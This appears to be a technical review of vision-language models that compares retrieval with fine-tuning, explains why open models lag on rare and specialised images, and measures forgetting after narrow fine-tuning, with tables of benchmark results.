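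Even with the right text in the prompt, as a perfect search would provide, LLaVA answered only 56.1% of questions correctly, compared with 75.0% for GPT-4.1. Retrieval can supply missing facts, but a closed model that reads and reasons better will still get more out of them. LLaVA scored 40.7% with retrieval, level with GPT-4.1 using web search, but LLaVA searched a prepared collection, which is probably easier than searching the web.

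Retrieval does not always beat training either. With retrieval, Hitachi's base model still gave useful answers to only 7 of 20 questions. Finding a passage in the manual was apparently not the main difficulty with the hardest support questions.

Retrieval lets people correct a fact by editing a document, and check which document an answer relied on. It also works with closed models.

### KFRA: a large gain without training

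Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing as Experts Do*, used retrieval to help a small open model outperform GPT-4o. Their system, KFRA, first finds the objects in an image and uses Google Lens, a visual search service, to find similar pictures on the web. From these it lists possible names. It then looks up each name on Wikipedia, extracts distinguishing features such as a red beak, and checks the image for them, sharpening the picture if necessary. A vision-language model then uses all the evidence to answer the question.

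KFRA combines existing tools and models without training any of them for these tasks.

They tested it on their own benchmark, FGExpertBench, which has 1,500 questions about 300 images of things such as birds, dogs and aircraft. GPT-4o helped write the questions, and experts checked them. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Type of question | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B with KFRA | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
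|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the object | 51.7 | 69.5 | 66.5 | 69.0 |
| Attributes | 63.3 | 72.5 | 65.3 | 69.4 |
| Actions | 75.5 | 83.7 | 67.4 | 71.4 |
| Counting | 53.3 | 65.3 | 61.3 | 69.3 |
| Reasoning | 56.7 | 70.7 | 68.5 | 68.7 |
| Outside knowledge | 56.7 | 69.4 | 61.2 | 72.1 |
| Average | 59.5 | 71.9 | 65.0 | 70.0 |

KFRA added 12.3 points, more than the starting gap to either closed model. The largest gain was in naming, which suggests the small model had often failed because it could not identify the object.

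KFRA's score depended on both the visual search, which finds the name, and the Wikipedia text, which supplies the facts. With the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B as its main model, KFRA scored 67.8%. It scored 49.6% without the Wikipedia text and 50.2% without the visual search.

KFRA's lead over Gemini is doubtful, however, because the average counts all six question types equally. Judging by the percentages, about 850 questions were about outside knowledge and only 49 about actions. If every question counted equally, KFRA would score about 70% and Gemini about 71%. KFRA would still lead GPT-4o by almost 7 points.

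GPT-4o and Gemini also had no retrieval, and Chen and colleagues could give a closed model the same evidence. The benchmark's images came from web searches, so Google Lens may sometimes have found the page a test image came from, with the subject named in the caption. The search would help much less with a farmer's new photograph. A hospital might not be able to use this version of KFRA, because it sends images to an outside service.

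### Which account fits which ability

In visual tasks, fine-tuning draws out knowledge when the vision encoder already captures the relevant detail, and adds knowledge when the encoder has to learn to detect it. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) fine-tuned a model to read diagrams. Training only the language model improved accuracy on every feature tested, so the encoder must already have captured useful information that the model had not been using. Training the encoder as well helped mainly with features it had represented only weakly. The tests on blood cells and tissue described earlier showed a similar contrast.

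Naming objects fits the second account better, provided the training data are specific, since general instruction data do little to improve it. In *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models*, Ghosh, Zhang and Schmidt (2026) tested whether models could choose the right name for flowers, pets, foods and other objects. Their LLaVA-style starting model scored 57.9%. A better language model raised the score to 63.0%, adding a better encoder raised it to 68.0%, and also training the language model during the captioning stage raised it to 73.4%. Qwen2-VL-7B scored 87.9%, and Ghosh and colleagues attribute most of the remaining difference to its much larger pretraining. When they replaced its two million instruction examples with LLaVA's general ones, its score fell by only 2.4 points.

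But they did not train on labelled examples of the categories they tested. Teams that do so can teach a model category names quickly, as with Amazon's dress styles and the features of fracture surfaces. The number of examples needed probably also depends on how often the category appeared in pretraining.

Recall usually fits the first account. The table shows the percentage of facts that each model in *Too Late to Recall* recalled about objects it had identified correctly. For the open models, the text column shows results for the original language model.

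| Model | Object named in text | Object shown in image | Image, with reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30 | 19 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30 | 28 | 43 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 49 | 53 | 56 |
| GPT-4o | 77 | 73 | 79 |

LLaVA's language model often contained the relevant fact but failed to retrieve it when given an image. Language models retrieve many facts in their early layers, but LLaVA identified the object only in later layers. Copying the early-layer signals from the original language model into LLaVA-style models corrected about 35% of these errors, compared with 16% when the signals were inserted at random positions. Asking Qwen2.5-VL-7B to reason before answering raised its score by 15 points without additional training.

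However, better access to stored knowledge cannot supply a fact that the language model never learned. Qwen2.5-VL-72B stayed 23 points behind GPT-4o even with reasoning. To close a gap like that, a team would have to supply many facts through training or retrieval.

Reasoning also fits the first account best, although tuning can draw out a lot of it. In Wang and colleagues' tests, training on worked solutions raised LLaMA-13B's score on school mathematics from 14.5% to 40.0%, but that training taught reasoning directly. Hitachi's model learned the facts in its manuals without getting much better at reasoning from them. Labelled images probably teach even less reasoning, which fits MedGemma's large gain on eye photographs and small gain on specialist exam questions. A team that needs expert reasoning should therefore start from a base model that already reasons well, and use its own data mainly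 to teach the names and facts the model lacks.

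## Why open models lag on material far from their training data

The names and facts a model lacks usually appeared rarely in its pretraining, which is probably the main reason open models do badly on unfamiliar material. Closed models have the same weakness, and some do worse on specialised images than the best open models. When closed models do better, the reason is hard to determine because their owners publish little about how they trained them.

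### Rare concepts

CLIP is a network trained to match images with captions, and many open vision-language models, including LLaVA, use a version of it as their vision encoder. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often the concepts in standard image tests appeared in five pretraining datasets. They then compared these counts with the performance of 34 models, some of which generate images. For classification, the relationship was roughly

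accuracy ≈ a + b · log₁₀(n)

where n is the number of pretraining examples that contain the concept, and a and b are constants.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a model recognises a concept 30% of the time after 100 examples, and each tenfold increase in examples adds 10 percentage points. The model would reach 50% with 10,000 examples, but it would need a million to reach 70%.

The pattern remained when the researchers controlled for pretraining images that closely resembled the test images, and when they used synthetic data. The models also did poorly on a new test of rare concepts.

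Later work extends this in two directions. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) examined how often two concepts appear together, using

PMI(x, y) = log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y)) ]

where p(x, y) is the share of captions that mention both concepts, and p(x) and p(y) are the shares that mention each one. If two concepts each appear in 1% of captions, they should appear together in 0.01% by chance. If they actually do so in 0.1%, the ratio is 10 and the PMI is positive. Accuracy was higher for pairs with a high PMI, both in CLIP and in vision-language models built on it. A model may therefore have trouble with two familiar things in an unfamiliar combination. *LongTail-Swap* (2025) found a similar weakness in small text-only models, which did much worse on rare words than on common ones. Increasing their pretraining text from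 10 million to 100 million words helped, even though the models stayed the same size.

These are correlations, and rare concepts might just be harder to recognise, as when two uncommon birds look almost alike. Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks*. They asked LLaVA yes-or-no questions about bird species, where guessing would score 50%. Its accuracy ranged from about 30% to nearly 90% depending on the species. After they fine-tuned it on equal numbers of images of each species, it did well on all of them. If some species were too hard for the model to learn, large differences should have remained.

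The researchers also found that the species names were almost absent from LLaVA's training data, so they attribute most of the original unevenness to LLaVA's language model. The image encoder is another possible source, since it was separately pretrained on web images. GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models were also uneven across categories.

The logarithmic pattern may also help explain why fine-tuning works so well on some narrow tasks. If a concept appeared 50 times in pretraining, fine-tuning on a hospital's 4,950 images of it would increase the total a hundredfold, which would add 20 points in the invented example. The same number of images would add almost nothing for a concept that had already appeared a million times. This is only a rough guide, because Udandarao and colleagues studied pretraining, not fine-tuning. A model probably also learns more from an expert's label than from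 a web caption, which may not match its image.

### Telling categories apart and naming them

A model may be able to distinguish two things without being able to name either. Yu and colleagues tested for this with a benchmark of 1.01 million questions. They compared models' answers with those of linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on an encoder's vectors. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

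| Images | Qwen3-VL, multiple choice | Qwen3-VL, probe | LLaVA, multiple choice | LLaVA, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, ordinary photographs | 92.3 | 55.7 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Dog breeds | 96.3 | 77.3 | 68.8 | 80.7 |
| Skin images | 66.5 | 72.5 | 41.8 | 81.3 |
| Aircraft, seen from above | 71.3 | 96.0 | 60.3 | 94.8 |

The probes correctly identified aircraft seen from above about 95% of the time, so both encoders captured the differences between the aircraft types. The full models did much worse, even though they only had to choose from a list. Yu and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty in specialised fields is connecting visual features to the right name, which they attribute to the scarcity of specialised concepts in pretraining. In the blood-cell test described earlier, a probe also did much better than the full model.

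The probe had some advantage in this comparison because it learned from labelled images of the same kind, which the full model did not. Fine-tuning on specialised images greatly improved the models' answers, but it would probably do so whatever the cause of their earlier mistakes. The cytology study offers better evidence, because adding one labelled example of each cell type to the prompt more than doubled Gemini 2.0 Flash's score. The prompt did not change the encoder, so the model must already have been able to see many of the differences between cell types. The naming explanation would be much weaker if examples like these made no difference.

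For ordinary aircraft and dogs, the researchers conclude the opposite, that the encoder is the main limit. This is less convincing because Qwen3-VL answered over 90% of those questions correctly using the same encoder. Either the list of options made the task much easier, or the probe missed information that the language model could use.

In another experiment, the researchers used models that can also generate images. With one of these, BAGEL, a probe identified 82.4% of real bird photographs but only 36.6% of the pictures BAGEL generated from the species' names. For aircraft, accuracy fell from 53.7% to 13.3%. BAGEL apparently had not learned what many of the named birds and aircraft look like, although it may just be bad at drawing fine details.

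A weak link between image and name also makes a model easy to mislead. Qwen2.5-VL answered 71.5% of yes-or-no questions about bird species correctly, but its accuracy fell to 28.7% when the prompt suggested a wrong species, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

Some visual detail is also lost before it reaches the language model. A probe on LLaVA's encoder identified 79.8% of birds, but a probe on the projector's output identified only 73.2%. Captions that call an albatross "a bird" may be partly responsible, since training on them does little to make the projector preserve differences between species. Retraining the projector on text with exact names raised its figure to 75.1%. But when the whole model was fine-tuned on birds, the better projector added less than a point, so this loss is probably a minor cause of the lag.

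### Encoder, language model and pretraining

In the object-naming study described earlier, Ghosh and colleagues also measured how each change to their LLaVA-style model affected three general benchmarks. The table compares those effects with the gains in naming, in percentage points. The last two rows cover the remaining difference between the improved model and Qwen2-VL-7B.

| Change | Naming | General questions |
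|---|---|---|
| Adding a captioning stage | +5.1 | +1.9 |
| Better language model | +5.1 | +7.1 |
| Better vision encoder | +5.0 | +1.2 |
| Training the language model during captioning | +5.4 | +0.4 |
| Switching to Qwen2-VL's base model | +12.1 | +11.2 |
| Using Qwen2-VL's instruction data | +2.4 | +1.3 |

The first four changes improved naming about equally in this sequence, but the gain from each depends on the order in which the researchers made them. Among the parts they swapped directly, the language model mattered most. The better language model raised naming by 7.5 points on average across six setups, while the better encoder added 4.5 points on average in models that had a captioning stage.

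Pretraining probably mattered more than either. Qwen2-VL was pretrained on about 1.4 trillion tokens, roughly 7,000 times as many as the captioning stage used in these experiments. If the extra data explained the whole 12.1-point difference, each tenfold increase would have added about 3 points. The researchers lacked the resources to test this, and Qwen2-VL also has a different architecture. If a LLaVA-style model trained on a similar amount of data still lagged well behind, the architecture would be a more likely cause.

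Detailed captions written by people did not improve naming. When the language model was trained during captioning, they gave a naming score of 72.3%, compared with 73.4% for captions collected from the web. Both sets had fewer than a million images, so both may have contained few examples of rare categories.

The study also shows that general benchmarks are a poor guide to this ability. CogVLM and LLaVA-NeXT-13B both averaged about 48% on eight general tests, but CogVLM scored 77.3% on naming and LLaVA-NeXT-13B scored 58.1%. A team choosing a base model for a specialised recognition task should test the candidates on that task, because models with the same general score may have very different starting gaps.

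### Model size and private data

Companies with closed models generally don't publish parameter counts or exactly what data they trained on. Outsiders also can't probe the encoders, because they can't read the vectors. Yu and colleagues could therefore question GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash but not probe them. The idea that closed models have learned more rare concepts because their owners have larger or private datasets is thus an inference. It fits GPT-4o's better recall of facts about objects it had identified, but a larger language model or better training after pretraining could also explain that result.

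Open models make it possible to compare the effects of size and training data. The table gives scores on Galaxy-10, a test with images of galaxies, and on *Scientists' First Exam* (2025), which has 66 kinds of task from astronomy, chemistry, earth science, life science and materials science. The scores come from two Wizwand leaderboard pages, *Scientific Multimodal Reasoning on Galaxy-10* and *Scientific Multimodal Reasoning on SFE*.

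| Model | Access | Parameters | Science exam | Galaxies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | closed | undisclosed | 44.1 | 57.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | closed | undisclosed | 43.0 | 25.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | closed | undisclosed | 37.6 | 15.8 |
| Intern-S1 | open | 241 billion | 44.0 | 48.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | open | 235 billion | 40.0 | 33.9 |
| S1-VL-32B | open | 32 billion | 43.1 | 51.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | open | 32 billion | 37.5 | 30.4 |
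| Intern-S1-mini | open | 8 billion | 36.9 | 39.1 |

Training material mattered more than size on the science exam and the galaxy test. The 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL scores only 2.5 points higher than the 32-billion-parameter version on the science exam and 3.5 points higher on the galaxy test. S1-VL-32B, a science-trained version of the smaller Qwen3-VL, improves on that model by 5.6 and 21.1 points. Even Intern-S1-mini, with 8 billion parameters, beats the largest Qwen3-VL on the galaxy test.

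There are some reasons for caution. Qwen3-VL-235B uses only 22 billion of its parameters for each token, so it is not simply seven times as large. The leaderboards list two versions of S1-VL, so its developers may have run the tests themselves. S1-VL was also trained on astronomy, possibly with images much like those in the galaxy test.

Making the encoder larger does not seem to help much either. Yu and colleagues compared three sizes of DINOv2, a vision model trained on images alone. On fine-grained categories, the middle size had an average accuracy 0.6 points higher than the smallest, and the largest added another 0.3. DINOv2, trained on 142 million carefully selected images, did at least as well as a CLIP-style encoder trained on over 2 billion image-text pairs from the web.

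A small open model can also match a closed model of about the same age at recognising some visual details. Yu and colleagues asked models about birds' features, such as wing colour and bill shape. InternVL3-7B and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored about the same on colour (47.4% and 47.2%), size and length, but Gemini led by 6 points on pattern and 18 on shape. The newer Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 61.2% on colour. Comparing an old 7-billion-parameter open model with the latest closed one therefore mixes the effect of openness with the effects of age and probably size.

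### Astronomical observations

If the lag were limited to open models, closed models should do well on images that are rare on the web. *A systematic evaluation of vision-language models for observational astronomical reasoning tasks* (Ren, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with AstroVLBench, a benchmark of more than 4,100 examples. Most of its tasks concern active galaxies, where a giant black hole at the centre is drawing in gas. The table gives accuracy in per cent for three of the four closed models and for the open Intern-S1-Pro. The second column shows what a model would score by always giving the most common answer, calculated from the number of examples of each type.

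| Task | Most common answer | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Intern-S1-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active or normal galaxy, from a colour image | 53.9 | 74.5 | 65.2 | 46.1 | 58.2 |
| Type of radio galaxy, sharp images | 52.3 | 84.6 | 66.1 | 47.2 | 65.1 |
| Type of radio galaxy, blurred images | 52.3 | 55.3 | 50.1 | 46.6 | 48.5 |
| Type of galaxy, from brightness at many wavelengths | 50.0 | 57.7 | 54.2 | 53.6 | 33.3 |
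| Type of object, from changes in brightness | 21.1 | 61.3 | 38.7 | 21.1 | 31.0 |
| Whether two hydrogen lines appear in a spectrum | 71.4 | 73.9 | 75.6 | 82.0 | 66.4 |

Gemini 3 Pro was clearly the best overall, but it beat the constant answer by only a few points on three of these tasks. Intern-S1-Pro scored higher than Claude Opus 4.5 on four of the six tasks, though its lead on the blurred radio images was slight. Its scores were close to GPT-5.2's on both sets of radio images. Claude classified every colour image as a normal galaxy. The closed models often differed more from each other than GPT-5.2 did from Intern-S1-Pro.

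On most tasks, the second open model, Qwen3-235B, gave the same answer to every question. Ren and colleagues identify the version they used by the name of a text-only Qwen model, not Qwen3-VL, so it may never have received the images. Its scores are therefore poor evidence about open vision-language models.

Specialist astronomy systems do much better on some of these tasks. Published systems reach 91.0% on radio galaxies, compared with 84.6% for Gemini, and between 94% and 100% on objects that change in brightness, compared with 61.3% for Gemini. The comparison is only rough because the specialist systems were trained for those tasks and tested on different data from Gemini.

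Closed models also seem to have trouble connecting knowledge with images. Claude Opus 4.5 scores about 85% on written astronomy questions, according to Ren and colleagues, so it does not lack general knowledge of the subject. The form of the data also matters. Gemini's accuracy rose from 61.3% to 74.6% when they gave it changes in brightness as a table of numbers instead of a plot, but fell from 57.7% to 51.8% when they did the same with brightness at different wavelengths.

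An astronomer also checked the reasoning behind a sample of correct answers about spectra. On average, 26% of them relied on physically wrong reasoning. The figure was about 25% for Intern-S1-Pro, 14% for Gemini and between 28% and 34% for the other closed models, so the open model was close to the average. All the closed models in the study date from 2025, and their successors may do better.

### Laboratory images

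Lau, Udumulla and colleagues (2026), in *VIALS*, ran a similar test with images from biology laboratories, such as gels, cell counts and maps of DNA. They describe the 161 tasks as straightforward for scientists in the relevant field. Models had to write an answer instead of choosing one. The researchers then repeated the test with tools that let the models run code to crop, enlarge and measure the images. The table gives each model's average accuracy over three runs, using the better result where the researchers tried two sets of tools.

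| Model | Access | Image only | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | closed | 26.5 | 49.1 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | closed | 26.5 | 60.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | closed | 24.4 | 65.8 |
| Kimi K3 | open | 20.9 | 64.2 |
| Grok 4.6 | closed | 20.5 | 45.8 |
| GLM-4.6V | open | 10.8 | 7.0 |

Without tools, the best closed models got only 26.5% right, and Kimi K3 was 5.6 points behind them. With tools, Kimi K3 came within 1.6 points of Claude Opus 5 and beat the other closed models. GLM-4.6V, an older open model, did worse with tools than without them. Open models therefore vary too much for one to represent them all.

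The mistakes also differed from those on aircraft and skin images. Lau and colleagues had a language model sort the errors by type. For every model tested, 83% to 93% came from misreading the image, such as by miscounting cells or overlooking a band on a gel. Misapplied scientific principles accounted for no more than 6.4%. Together with the large gains from tools, these results suggest that the models often had the knowledge they needed but could not measure the image accurately enough to use it. More labelled examples might therefore help less here than they do with naming, and a team may gain more by giving its model tools to enlarge and measure the image.

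These scores may already be out of date. On Artificial Analysis' VIALS-AA, which appears to be a version of the same test, Gemini 4 Carbon has since solved 64% of the tasks in all three runs. In August, no model reached 17% by that measure without tools. Part of the rise could come from a different setup, particularly if the newer test allowed tools, but closed models have probably improved a great deal on images like these.

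## What narrow fine-tuning costs outside the trained task

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can make it worse at other tasks. The drop ranges from nothing to most of the model's general performance, depending on which weights a team trains, how heavily, and on what kinds of answers. Researchers call this forgetting, although the model often still has the ability and has only changed how it answers.

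A related problem is shortcut learning, in which a model lowers its training loss without acquiring the intended skill. The simplest shortcut is for the model to change its default answer.

### How a new default answer lowers the loss

Suppose 80% of a hospital's training photographs show healthy eyes and each of the four disease grades accounts for 5%. A model that gives all five grades a probability of 0.2 has an average loss of 1.61. If it instead gives "healthy" 0.8 and each other grade 0.05 for every photograph, the average loss falls by about half, to 0.78, though the model is no better at telling the grades apart. The model learns this change easily because it helps with most of the examples at once, whereas learning to detect microaneurysms helps only with the photographs that contain them.

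In *MIRAGE* (2026), researchers removed the images from a large set of chest X-ray questions and fine-tuned a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on the remaining text. On the held-out test, it outscored every frontier multimodal model tested and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Without images, it must have relied on patterns in the questions and answer options. A vision-language model tuned on the same questions could learn those patterns too.

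Medical tuning does not guarantee that a model uses the image well, either. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), a text-only version of MedGemma beat the open medical model LLaVA-Med by 4.6 points on the questions both answered. The text-only model answered yes to 92.6% of questions about whether a finding was present. Gemma 4, a general open model, scored 14 points higher than the text-only model, so the image did help a model that could use it.

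A new default learned in fine-tuning can also spread to other tasks. In *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*, Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025) trained the open LLaVA-OneVision-7B to count objects and measured how likely it was to produce number words when captioning ordinary pictures. One caption read "There are 2 photos in the photo". The more likely number words became, the lower the model scored on eight general benchmarks, with a rank correlation of −0.84.

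Much of this loss was reversible. When the researchers trained the whole model, its general average fell from 76% to 63% after the counting task, then rose to 74% after training on pathology questions. The model is unlikely to have relearned how to read charts and documents from pathology questions, so it had probably kept most of those abilities after the counting task.

### Matching drawings to parts

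In *Blueprint2CAD*, Valverde, Xie-Li and colleagues (2026) asked models whether an engineering drawing and a shaded computer image showed the same mechanical part. The drawing always showed the front of the part, but the image could show any of six sides, so a model usually had to work out how the part would look from another direction. Half of the 1,000 test pairs matched.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B with LoRA on 20,000 other pairs. They also tested the model on a related task it had not trained on, in which it had to choose which of four images showed the part in a drawing. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

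| Test | Qwen3-VL-8B | After tuning | Gemini 3.6 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, all pairs | 67.0 | 68.5 | 65.4 |
| True pairs accepted | 61.0 | 44.0 | 35.6 |
| False pairs rejected | 72.9 | 93.0 | 95.2 |
| Matching with dimensions shown, all pairs | 66.0 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| True pairs accepted | 54.0 | 51.0 | 41.2 |
| False pairs rejected | 78.0 | 88.8 | 92.8 |
| Choosing among four images | 31.7 | 24.1 | 69.0 |

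The 1.5-point gain without dimensions could easily be chance (p = 0.39), but the 3.9-point gain with dimensions probably is not (p = 0.03). In both cases, the model improved only by answering "no" more often. It also got worse at recognising parts from above and below, which were already the hardest views. Without dimensions, the share of true pairs it accepted fell from 21% to 14% for views from above and from 31% to 19% for views from below.

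The training pairs were half true and half false, so the model was not just copying the more common answer. A likelier cause is that 70% of the false training pairs showed parts with very similar outlines. The model had to learn to reject close resemblances, and it seems to have applied the same strict standard to true pairs. The false pairs in the test were not chosen to look alike, so it was easier for the model to reject more of them.

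Whether this change is useful depends on how often the pairs match in practice. The test results without dimensions imply that tuning would raise accuracy from 72% to 88% if 10% of pairs matched, but lower it from 62% to 49% if 90% did. The test's overall accuracy doesn't show this difference because half of its pairs matched and half didn't.

The tuned model scored 24.1% on the four-way choice, no better than guessing, apparently because it counted the drawing as image A. It gave the letter immediately after the correct one on 54.1% of the questions, and on 12.9% it answered E, which was not an option. If it had labelled the images correctly, it would have scored about 54%, well above the base model's 31.7% but below Gemini's 69.0%. Tuning may therefore have improved the model's ability to match parts while damaging its ability to follow the question. The improvement could be smaller than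 it appears, because the base model may have made the same mistake, and Valverde and colleagues do not say how often it did.

The tuned model had also stopped following instructions to reason step by step before judging a pair, and replied with a single word every time.

On the matching task, the tuned 8-billion-parameter model matched the best closed model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which scored 67.0%, but it had already tied with Luna before tuning. On the four-way choice, the tuned model was 45 points behind Gemini, a gap that would not show up in results from the matching task alone. This was a small experiment on one graphics processor, with parts from a single computer-generated collection, and more training or better-chosen false pairs might give a different result. The researchers also used different methods to generate the base and tuned models' answers, which may have affected the scores slightly.

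### A fixed shift inside the model

In *The Illusion of Expertise*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for a change of default inside versions of Qwen2.5-VL-3B that the AdaMLLM team had fine-tuned on biomedicine, food and remote sensing. On MMStar, a general multiple-choice test about images, the base model scored 55.0% and the biomedical version 34.7%. The food version scored 52.5% and the remote-sensing version 54.2%. With 600 questions, these two smaller drops could be due to chance.

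As a model processes a request, each layer computes a vector for every token, called a hidden state. The researchers gave the same inputs to the base and tuned models and subtracted one model's hidden states from the other's. They describe the difference as

h_tuned(x) − h_base(x) = μ + ν(x)

where x is the image, μ is the part of the change that is the same for every image, and ν(x) is the part that depends on the image and averages zero.

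Much of the change from tuning was a fixed shift that did not depend on the image. The researchers measured the average difference again with the wrong image, no image, a blank image and random noise. If tuning had mainly improved how the models extract information from images, the difference should have shrunk when there was no information to extract. Averaged over the three fields, its relative size was 0.265 with the correct image, 0.285 with a blank one and 0.282 with noise.

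To test whether the shift caused the accuracy loss, they subtracted α · μ from the hidden states in eight layers while the biomedical model answered. With α at 0.6, its MMStar score rose from 34.7% to 45.7%, recovering 54% of the loss. With α at 1.2, the score fell to 3.0%. Subtracting the other two fields' shifts made the model worse, and subtracting random vectors of the same size had little effect on average. The table shows the best result on each of four general tests.

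| Test | Base model | Biomedical version | After subtraction | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMStar | 55.0 | 34.7 | 45.7 | 54% |
| MMBench | 80.0 | 57.8 | 70.7 | 58% |
| RealWorldQA | 65.8 | 32.3 | 58.0 | 77% |
| HallusionBench | 62.3 | 28.2 | 52.3 | 71% |

These recoveries are somewhat overstated, because the researchers picked the α that scored best on the test questions themselves. But 0.6 was best on three of the four tests, so luck probably explains little of the effect.

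Zeng and colleagues argue that the shift makes the model rely less on the image. They measured how much the loss on a reference answer rose when they replaced the correct image with another from the same field. On general questions, it rose by 1.05 for the base model and 0.73 for the biomedical version, so the tuned model depended less on the image. But on questions from the trained fields, the tuned models were more sensitive to the image in 8 of 24 comparisons.

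Reduced sensitivity to images also fails to explain the losses well in some architectures. Biomedical versions of LLaVA-NeXT-8B and Llama-3.2-11B lost almost no sensitivity to images, yet LLaVA-NeXT's MMStar score fell from 53.5% to 38.7% and Llama's from 32.7% to 7.2%. Subtracting the shift recovered 46% of LLaVA-NeXT's loss but only 2% of Llama's. Since LLaVA-NeXT recovered so much despite having lost almost no sensitivity, the shift must also lower scores in another way.

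Answer format may explain part of the loss. Guessing would score about 25% on MMStar, so a model that scores 7.2% is probably failing to give a usable answer to many questions. The researchers allowed only 32 tokens per answer, and Cheng and colleagues had trained AdaMLLM to write its reasoning before its conclusion, so the limit may have cut some answers short. Format cannot be the whole explanation, because the food and remote-sensing versions of Qwen had similar training and lost little.

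All the released checkpoints in the study come from one project, and the largest has 11 billion parameters. Training on biomedical data can also do less damage than this. When Zeng and colleagues trained the same base model themselves, using LoRA and 20,000 of the AdaMLLM project's biomedical examples, it scored 55.5% on MMStar, about the same as before training.

### Mixing in general data

The most common remedy is to include general examples in the training data, as Google did with MedGemma. The *RecGPT-V3 Technical Report* (2026) reports a large effect from doing this with a language model adapted for recommender systems. The model scored 94.3% on school mathematics before specialised training, 92.7% after training that included general data, and 4.7% after training without it. On MMLU, where guessing would score 25%, the version trained without general data scored 0.12%, apparently because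 its answers were no longer in the required form.

But adding general data does not always prevent forgetting. *TwinBrainVLA* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-VL-4B only on robot movements cut its score on POPE, a test of whether objects are present in an image, from 88.9% to 0.04%. Making half of the training data general did not prevent the damage. In *CapTrack* (2026), which trained text models on legal material, adding general data reduced forgetting of some abilities but increased it for others. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that repeating examples from the original pretraining data greatly reduced forgetting, but that a model's limited capacity makes some loss unavoidable. Most teams could not follow that method exactly, because developers of open models rarely publish their pretraining data.

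The number of examples is a poor measure of how much general data a training mixture contains. In *Aloe-Vision*, Guasch-Martí, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) found that datasets with long answers had too much influence on their medical model, so they balanced the data by answer tokens. In their final mixture, 100,000 general text conversations contributed 117 million answer tokens, while 1.26 million questions from the largest medical image collection contributed 175 million. General data made up about 28% of all answer tokens, and the researchers report medical gains without a loss of general ability.

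### Penalising the shift

Zeng and colleagues tried to prevent the fixed shift during training by adding a penalty, or regulariser, to the loss:

L = L_answers + λ · ‖mean(h_tuned) − mean(h_base)‖² / d

where L_answers is the ordinary training loss, the means are taken over a batch of examples at one layer, d is the length of the vectors, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty discourages a change in the average hidden state but still lets the model respond differently to different images.

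The table compares it with training on an equal mixture of biomedical and general data. The last column shows how much sensitivity to images fell on general questions. Lower is better in every column.

| Training | Size of shift | Loss on general answers | Reduction in image sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical data only | 25.77 | 0.872 | 0.318 |
| Half general data | 24.91 | 0.748 | 0.255 |
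| Regulariser | 0.71 | 0.782 | 0.241 |
| Regulariser and second penalty | 0.79 | 0.631 | 0.199 |

The regulariser almost eliminated the shift at the layer where the researchers applied it. But general data lowered the loss on general answers slightly more than the regulariser did, which suggests that the size of the shift is an imperfect measure of the damage. Adding a second penalty, which kept the tuned model's answers close to the base model's when the image was missing or wrong, gave the best results. Training with both penalties took about twice as long as training with the regulariser alone.

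The regulariser's effect on general accuracy is unproven. The model scored 56.0% on MMStar with it and 55.5% without it, so there was no real loss to prevent. These results do not show that the regulariser would have prevented the released biomedical model's 20-point fall.

### Training fewer weights

Another remedy is to freeze the weights that most directly affect the model's choice of words. Besides attention layers, a language model has feed-forward layers, which process each token's vector separately. In each feed-forward layer, two matrices detect features and a third, the output matrix, writes the result back into the vector. Zhu and colleagues trained different parts of LLaVA-OneVision on five tasks in a row: naming birds, counting, answering pathology questions, reading text and telling the time. The table gives the changes in percentage points, averaged over three task orders.

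| Part trained | Gain on each task when trained | Change on general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model | +29.9 | −27.4 |
| Language model | +31.8 | −23.3 |
| Vision encoder | +9.6 | −10.8 |
| Feed-forward layers, except output matrices | +30.5 | −2.1 |
| Attention layers | +24.9 | −0.6 |

Freezing the output matrices kept nearly all of the learning and avoided most of the forgetting. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, training only the attention layers added 16.1 points on the new tasks and raised the general average by 0.6, whereas training the whole language model lowered that average by 24.6. LLaVA-NeXT forgot more, losing 7.7 points even with attention-only training.

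Fine-tuning on just one task does much less harm. When Zhu and colleagues trained LLaVA-OneVision's language model on a single task, the model's average score on general tasks fell by a mean of 2.8 points. The drop was 7.7 points after training on counting and 0.7 after training on pathology questions. There was no drop after training on bird names, even though accuracy on that task rose by 40 points.

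LoRA often reduces forgetting, partly because the model learns less. *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (2026) measured how much of its accuracy on everyday objects CLIP kept after specialised training. On satellite images, full fine-tuning reached 97.2% accuracy and kept 41.2% of the old accuracy, while LoRA reached 95.2% and kept 86.4%. On traffic signs, full fine-tuning reached 94.6% and kept 7.0%, while LoRA reached only 80.8% but kept 67.2%.

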